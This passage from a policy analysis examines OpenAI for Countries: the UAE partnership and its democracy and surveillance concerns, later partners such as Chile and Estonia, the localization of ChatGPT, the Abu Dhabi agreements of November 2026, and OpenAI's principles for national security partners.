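OpenAI has also promoted the program in Canada, where the government is spending C$2 billion on AI computing. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders raise another objection, that an American company remains subject to American law and its own commercial interests even if its data center is in Canada. They prefer a public model such as Apertus, which Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released in 2025. Anyone can use Apertus for free, though they put it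 a year or two behind the leading commercial models.

Duffy fears that a partner government will have too much control over what its citizens hear from ChatGPT. Schneier and Sanders fear that the government will depend on a service it cannot sufficiently control. Both can be right, because a ministry might be able to shape ChatGPT's answers and still be unable to inspect the model or keep it running if OpenAI withdrew.

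Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has faced a similar charge over money from Abu Dhabi.

### The replies, and the argument about China

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the program at a forum in Malaysia on May 28, 2025. "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering," Kwon said, according to Schwartz. G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, said on the same panel that countries would have to balance autonomy against cost, for instance by using open-source models for some government services.

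Kwon's image is a fair answer to Schneier and Sanders, since most countries cannot afford to build a leading model but can still decide what to use one for. It does not answer Duffy's objection, because people in the UAE cannot vote out those who do the steering, as voters in a democracy can.

OpenAI's broader defense is that someone will supply these countries, and it should be an American company. Altman told the Senate that as much of the world as possible should adopt American technology, and Lehane told Axios that the world was about to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the Gulf investment "hugely beneficial for the United States". On this view, refusing the UAE would have let China supply it instead.

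The UAE's history gives this argument some support. The country had close ties to China and agreed to give up the AI part of them in exchange for American chips, which Washington could hardly have achieved by refusing to sell. But the threat of losing the UAE to China was weaker than it sounded. If Biden officials were right about China's chip shortage, a buyer that wanted a gigawatt of computing power had few other suppliers. Hendrix adds that Europe and India were trying to develop alternatives to both the US and China. Those might suit a country that wants a useful public chatbot, but they would not have replaced the computing power Abu Dhabi was buying.

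Even if the China argument succeeds, it shows only that the deal is good for American influence. The deal could still help the Emirati government watch its citizens more efficiently. To defend the deal as democratic, OpenAI would have to argue that an American operator will refuse requests that a Chinese one would accept. That is plausible, because OpenAI and Oracle run the cluster and OpenAI controls its models. But OpenAI would have to be willing to refuse an important customer, and people outside the company would have little way of knowing whether it had.

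### The UAE under OpenAI's March 2025 tests

If the White House had adopted the tiers that OpenAI proposed in March 2025, officials would have had to decide which tier the UAE belonged in. The table applies the proposal's tests for countries, then its possible security conditions for data centers.

| Test or condition | What is known about the UAE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An American ally | It hosts US troops, and OpenAI spoke of "helping allies" when it announced the deal | Depends on the definition |
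| A commitment to democratic AI | Its published promises cover diversion and customers | None in public |
| Use of AI to promote citizens' freedoms | More access to ChatGPT, but also AI surveillance, according to The Preamble | Doubtful |
| A low risk of diversion | Past ties to China, then new promises and reporting duties | Disputed |
| No arms embargo or alignment with China | In the middle tier of the Biden rule, and agreed to cut AI ties with China | Passes |
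| No Chinese equipment | Nvidia chips and Cisco networking | Passes, as planned |
| Corporate control by Tier I companies | OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster, but G42 builds it and probably owns the chips | Depends on the UAE's own tier |
| No military or intelligence work for human rights violators | Officials may house Emirati military data in the wider project | Depends on who counts as a violator |
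| Strong controls on cybersecurity, models and staff | OpenAI and the US license conditions require them | Promised |

Under the longer version of the test, the UAE goes into Tier I if it counts as an ally, even if it promises nothing about democracy. G42 then becomes a Tier I company, which also settles the question of corporate control. Under the shorter version, officials would have to decide whether the UAE uses AI to give its citizens more freedom, and the reports of surveillance would count heavily against it.

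The UAE, which OpenAI chose as its first partner, may not have fit any tier of OpenAI's own ranking. If it is not an ally, it falls outside all the tiers because it has made no public commitment, unless officials found a history of diversion.

The condition on human rights violators could have caused the most trouble. If Washington classed the UAE as one, the cluster could not do work for the Emirati armed forces or intelligence services, even though the country's national security adviser controls the company building it.

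## Late 2025 to December 2026: later partners, localized ChatGPT and new rules on partners

Most of OpenAI's other partner countries are democracies. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) listed eleven partner countries. In its 2025 ratings, Freedom House classed ten of them as "Free" and the UAE as "Not Free". Of the three that joined later, Malta and Chile are also Free and Singapore is "Partly Free". Twelve of the thirteen partners other than the UAE are therefore Free.

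### Data centers and training agreements

The first five countries in the table have data center projects, and the other eight have agreements mainly about training people and getting them to use AI. The details for Malta and Chile come from *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026), and those for Singapore come from *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information). The rest come from OpenAI.

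| Country | Date | Main agreement | Progress (as of January 2026 for the first ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | October 2025 | New data center capacity | Planned |
| Australia | By January 2026 | A$7 billion AI campus in Sydney, developed by the company NEXTDC | Planned |
| Norway | By January 2026 | Stargate Norway, a data center powered by hydropower | No operating capacity given |
| South Korea | By January 2026 | Computing capacity with Samsung and SK | Planned |
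| United Kingdom | By January 2026 | An AI infrastructure project | Announced |
| Estonia | By January 2026 | ChatGPT Edu, the version for education, in secondary schools | In every secondary school |
| Germany | By January 2026 | AI for government agencies through the software company SAP | Planned |
| Greece | By January 2026 | AI in schools, teacher training and help for startups | School pilots running, startup program launched |
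| Ireland | By January 2026 | Training for small businesses and founders | No results given |
| Italy | By January 2026 | Technology and mentoring for startups | No results given |
| Malta | May 2026 | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens | Agreed |
| Singapore | 2026 | An applied AI laboratory, as part of a commitment of over S$300 million by OpenAI | Announced |
| Chile | November 2026 | AI training for civil servants and help for startups | Work plan still to come |

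Only the data center projects resemble the national Stargates that OpenAI offered in May 2025, and some of them are tentative. OpenAI's *Argentina’s AI opportunity* (2025) says that the company and Sur Energy, which leads the project, hope to bring Stargate to Latin America. It mentions talks with President Javier Milei but treats the data center as a prospect. OpenAI counts collaborations with companies as well as governments, so a country can be on the list even if its government hasn't bought or promised anything.

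Education for Countries, a separate program for schools and universities, has a wider membership. Its first partners included Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia and Trinidad and Tobago. Freedom House rated Jordan Partly Free and Kazakhstan Not Free in 2025.

### George Osborne's economic argument

George Osborne, a former British finance minister, now leads OpenAI for Countries and argues for it mainly on economic grounds. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warned that countries that make little use of AI could fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. The overhang is the gap between what AI tools can do and what people typically do with them.

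To measure it, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. It compared subscribers to the same paid plan, ChatGPT Plus. A heavy user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many tokens as the median user. Across more than 70 countries, people in the leading countries used three times as many as those in the lagging ones. Even among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

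These figures show that people use ChatGPT very unequally, but not whether heavy use makes a country richer. Reasoning tokens measure how much work the model did, which can be as much for a pointless question as for a valuable one. To connect use with productivity, OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But those people may have had jobs that suited the tools better.

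The comparison between countries probably also reflects differences in who subscribes. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. But a Plus subscription costs $20 a month, a larger share of income in Pakistan than in Norway, so Pakistani subscribers are probably unusually keen users. OpenAI acknowledges this bias in its note on methods. It also stands to gain from closing the overhang, since that means people using more of its products.

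Osborne's post does not mention democracy. In the longer report, the word "democratic" appears only in the entries for Norway, the United Kingdom and the UAE. OpenAI wrote that Stargate Norway anchors "Europe's democratic AI network" and that Stargate UAE anchors the Middle East's "democratic AI rails". For the UAE, "democratic" can describe only the technology or its promised use.

The economic argument also gives OpenAI no reason to prefer one kind of government to another, because if learning to use AI benefits students in Estonia, it also benefits students in Kazakhstan. That is a respectable reason to work in Kazakhstan, but it is unrelated to the contest between democratic and autocratic AI that Lehane described in 2025.

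### Chile and the American SI Exports Program

A country can now join OpenAI for Countries while committing to little, as the agreement with Chile shows. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum of understanding at a conference in California on November 17, 2026. The two sides will explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork and train civil servants to use it safely. OpenAI may also give startups technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set the goals and draw up a first work plan.

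The memorandum is not binding. It contains "no investment or purchasing commitment", according to OpenAI's announcement, which Constantin quotes. The parties will agree later on what each will provide.

Chilean critics therefore worry mostly about what could follow the memorandum. It does not give OpenAI access to state databases, according to Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026), but the researcher Claudia López told Cooperativa that future contracts could concentrate citizens' information with one provider. *OpenAI en Chile* (2026), a column in El Mostrador, warned that the government, in its hurry to modernize, could give a company too much influence over priorities that the public should set.

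Chile has some protection against this because it already had a national AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries, and so had its own priorities before OpenAI arrived. But civil servants who learn on one company's tools may well prefer them when their ministry later buys software, and OpenAI will have helped write the work plan. An open tender would reduce that advantage, and Chile is free to hold one because the memorandum is non-binding.

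The US government supports the partnership through the American SI Exports Program, in which OpenAI is an "anchor partner". "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The Commerce Department runs the program, which carries out the AI Action Plan's idea of selling "full-stack" packages abroad. When the program was still called the American AI Exports Program, the department invited groups of companies to propose such packages, according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*.

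The program helps American companies find customers and close deals. The law firm Baker Botts' note *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes a government export team, a website that connects sellers with "trusted foreign buyers", and support from trade officers and ambassadors around the world. The Commerce Department is also setting up an office in San Francisco where AI companies can get this help, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center*. Constantin says Washington has also pushed federal financing for AI exports.

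The export program probably supports the agreement, in which nobody buys anything, because training and mentoring can lead to sales later. On the center's page, the International Trade Administration does not define an anchor partner, explain what makes a foreign buyer "trusted", or mention how a buyer's government treats its citizens. Neither side has announced a pledge by Chile on democratic AI of the kind OpenAI proposed in March 2025.

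### How OpenAI localizes ChatGPT

OpenAI localizes ChatGPT by adapting an existing model. A model first learns from an enormous collection of text, which is the expensive part. OpenAI can then train it further on a much smaller set of examples, a stage called post-training. According to Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, post-training can help a model make better use of a local dialect that appeared in the original text.

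Post-training also shapes which questions a model refuses and how it describes a controversy. A government could therefore want to use post-training to teach a model the government's political views as well as the local dialect.

OpenAI set out limits on the use of its models in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on February 6, 2026. These limits are based on the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. Some "red-line principles" apply to every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life.

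The company makes stricter promises about products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must state what type of information is missing and why. ChatGPT must also identify any information OpenAI has added.

If a country banned material promoting gay rights, an example Albergotti uses, ChatGPT could refuse a question on the subject, but it would have to tell the user that the law forbids an answer. In 2023 OpenAI had wanted the public to deliberate on how AI should handle such subjects, but under the 2026 policy each country's law can determine what ChatGPT omits.

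The least controversial localized ChatGPT is in Estonia, where OpenAI is piloting a version for students that follows the national curriculum and local teaching methods. According to OpenAI, more than 60% of Estonian teachers already used ChatGPT Edu every week by January 2026, but that figure doesn't show whether localization improves learning.

### The version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported in Semafor that the company was working with G42 on a ChatGPT adapted to the UAE's language, political outlook and limits on speech. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the government would use this version. An unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The public would continue to get the global ChatGPT, with restrictions where Emirati law requires them.

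Whether the policy would allow a chatbot to follow the monarchy's political line depends on who uses the chatbot and who provides it. In the public ChatGPT, OpenAI could omit illegal material and tell users it had done so, but it could not slant the facts in the monarchy's favor. For example, an answer about a jailed activist could leave out banned details and note the omission, but could not describe the trial as fair merely because the government does.

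The version for officials is a harder case because OpenAI's promises on balanced facts and visible omissions apply to products it provides directly to consumers, which probably don't include a tool built with G42 for ministries. The red lines would still apply, but few people would say that a chatbot crosses the one on large-scale manipulation by drafting speeches in line with government policy, since a press office does roughly the same thing.

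A stricter reading is also possible, because OpenAI wrote that the Model Spec's rules apply everywhere it deploys its models and limit what localization can change. If the rule on objectivity is one of these, a chatbot for officials could not misstate facts either. The policy does not make clear which reading is right, but OpenAI could settle the question by extending its consumer promises to governments.

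The distinction would matter most if a ministry put its version on a public website. A resident who asked it about a protest might get the government's account without knowing that anyone had adjusted it. At that scale, the red line on manipulation would be a much stronger reason to object, even if G42 rather than OpenAI provided the service.

Semafor's report cites one person on what the UAE wanted while the two sides were still working out the details, but it does not show that OpenAI agreed. Albergotti doubts that governments can control chatbots as well as they controlled social media, because users find ways around restrictions and can run open-source models on their own devices. Those workarounds would help a curious resident more than someone who must use the ministry's chatbot to get a permit.

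### The November 2026 agreements in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026, while Altman was visiting the crown prince. One covers the emirate's administration. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* reported that under the "Machine-Readable Government" initiative, officials and OpenAI translate a set of regulations into a form that AI systems can process. The systems then help officials check whether applications for permits and certificates comply. A first pilot, on food imports, is running.

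The design sensibly lets officials trace each assessment to the rule behind it and keeps them responsible for the final decision. An importer whose shipment fails could learn which rule it failed, if officials share the assessment. But tracing a decision to a rule does not make the rule fair. If Abu Dhabi extended the system to permits for public meetings, the system would apply restrictions on assembly just as it applies food standards.

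The state oil company, ADNOC, signed an agreement to use OpenAI's models across its operations. Mubadala will use the models to analyze investments and assess risks. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, is a party to both deals and to the five-year agreement on government, business and education. G42 is therefore OpenAI's partner in much of its Emirati business, as well as in the data center.

OpenAI also has a financial reason to keep its partner Abu Dhabi happy. MGX bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, Albergotti reported. When OpenAI signed the November agreements, funds in the region were reportedly discussing a further financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). If OpenAI had to cut off a ministry for breaking its rules, it could be punishing a government whose funds it wanted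 as investors.

### OpenAI's principles for national security partners

OpenAI adopted stricter rules for partnerships with armed forces, intelligence agencies and police, and published them on July 8, 2026, with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). In these principles, the company wrote that being an American ally or partner "is not enough on its own", because some allies and partners do not fit a framework based on democracy. It will also consider democratic governance, individual rights and oversight, as well as the risks of the particular use.

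This reverses part of the March 2025 proposal, which was lenient toward allies. It also makes how a country governs itself a separate test, which none of the three January 2025 principles did. OpenAI says it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if a partner persistently departs from its principles.

OpenAI will not support mass surveillance of a country's own population. It also will not support systems that make high-stakes decisions about people without human judgment, such as automatically deciding that someone meets the legal standard for arrest. It says the human judgment must be real, since an official who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day may be checking none of them. It may support military work, including offensive operations, because it thinks the line between offense and defense is too unclear to serve as a rule.

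Some of these limits depend on the partner's laws. The surveillance ban covers monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", and OpenAI will not help a government retaliate against people for the "lawful" exercise of their rights. In a country where criticizing the ruler is a crime, the police could argue that they were authorized to monitor critics and that the criticism was unlawful. OpenAI answers this well elsewhere in the document, where it says it should not deploy powerful systems if nobody suitable can meaningfully oversee their use. A government without independent courts or a strong legislature would struggle to meet that condition.

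Outsiders may find it hard to see how OpenAI applies the principles. The company plans to build a body of decisions, similar to case law, but promises to share them within the company, subject to legal and security limits. A court's precedents constrain it partly because the losing side can read them and complain when the court ignores them.

In August OpenAI followed up with *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), an initiative to help oversight bodies understand and supervise the use of AI for national security. This could be valuable where a parliamentary committee or an inspector has legal powers but little technical expertise. It offers less to people in countries where no independent body has such powers, because the initiative cannot supply them.

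The July principles cover both current and future partnerships, including OpenAI's work with the US Department of War, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes national security partnership principles for government AI use*. They apply only to national security and law enforcement, so they don't cover Estonian schools, Chilean civil service training or Abu Dhabi's food import checks. If the Abu Dhabi police bought OpenAI's models through Inception42, the principles should apply, but OpenAI would have to know what the police were doing with the models.

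For the rest of the program, OpenAI's web page has carried a note since September 12, 2025, directing readers to the principles that guide its work with countries. These principles can guide OpenAI's choice of partners, but they bind a government only if it agrees to them in a contract. Chile's memorandum binds neither side. The official account of the Abu Dhabi agreements mentions a shared commitment to "safety, accessibility and responsible innovation" but no limits on surveillance or political use.

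The Model Spec's red lines apply to the whole program, and OpenAI can train its models to follow them without a partner's agreement. They forbid persecution and mass surveillance, whether by an education ministry or an army. They restrict what a partner may do with a model, but not which governments can become partners.
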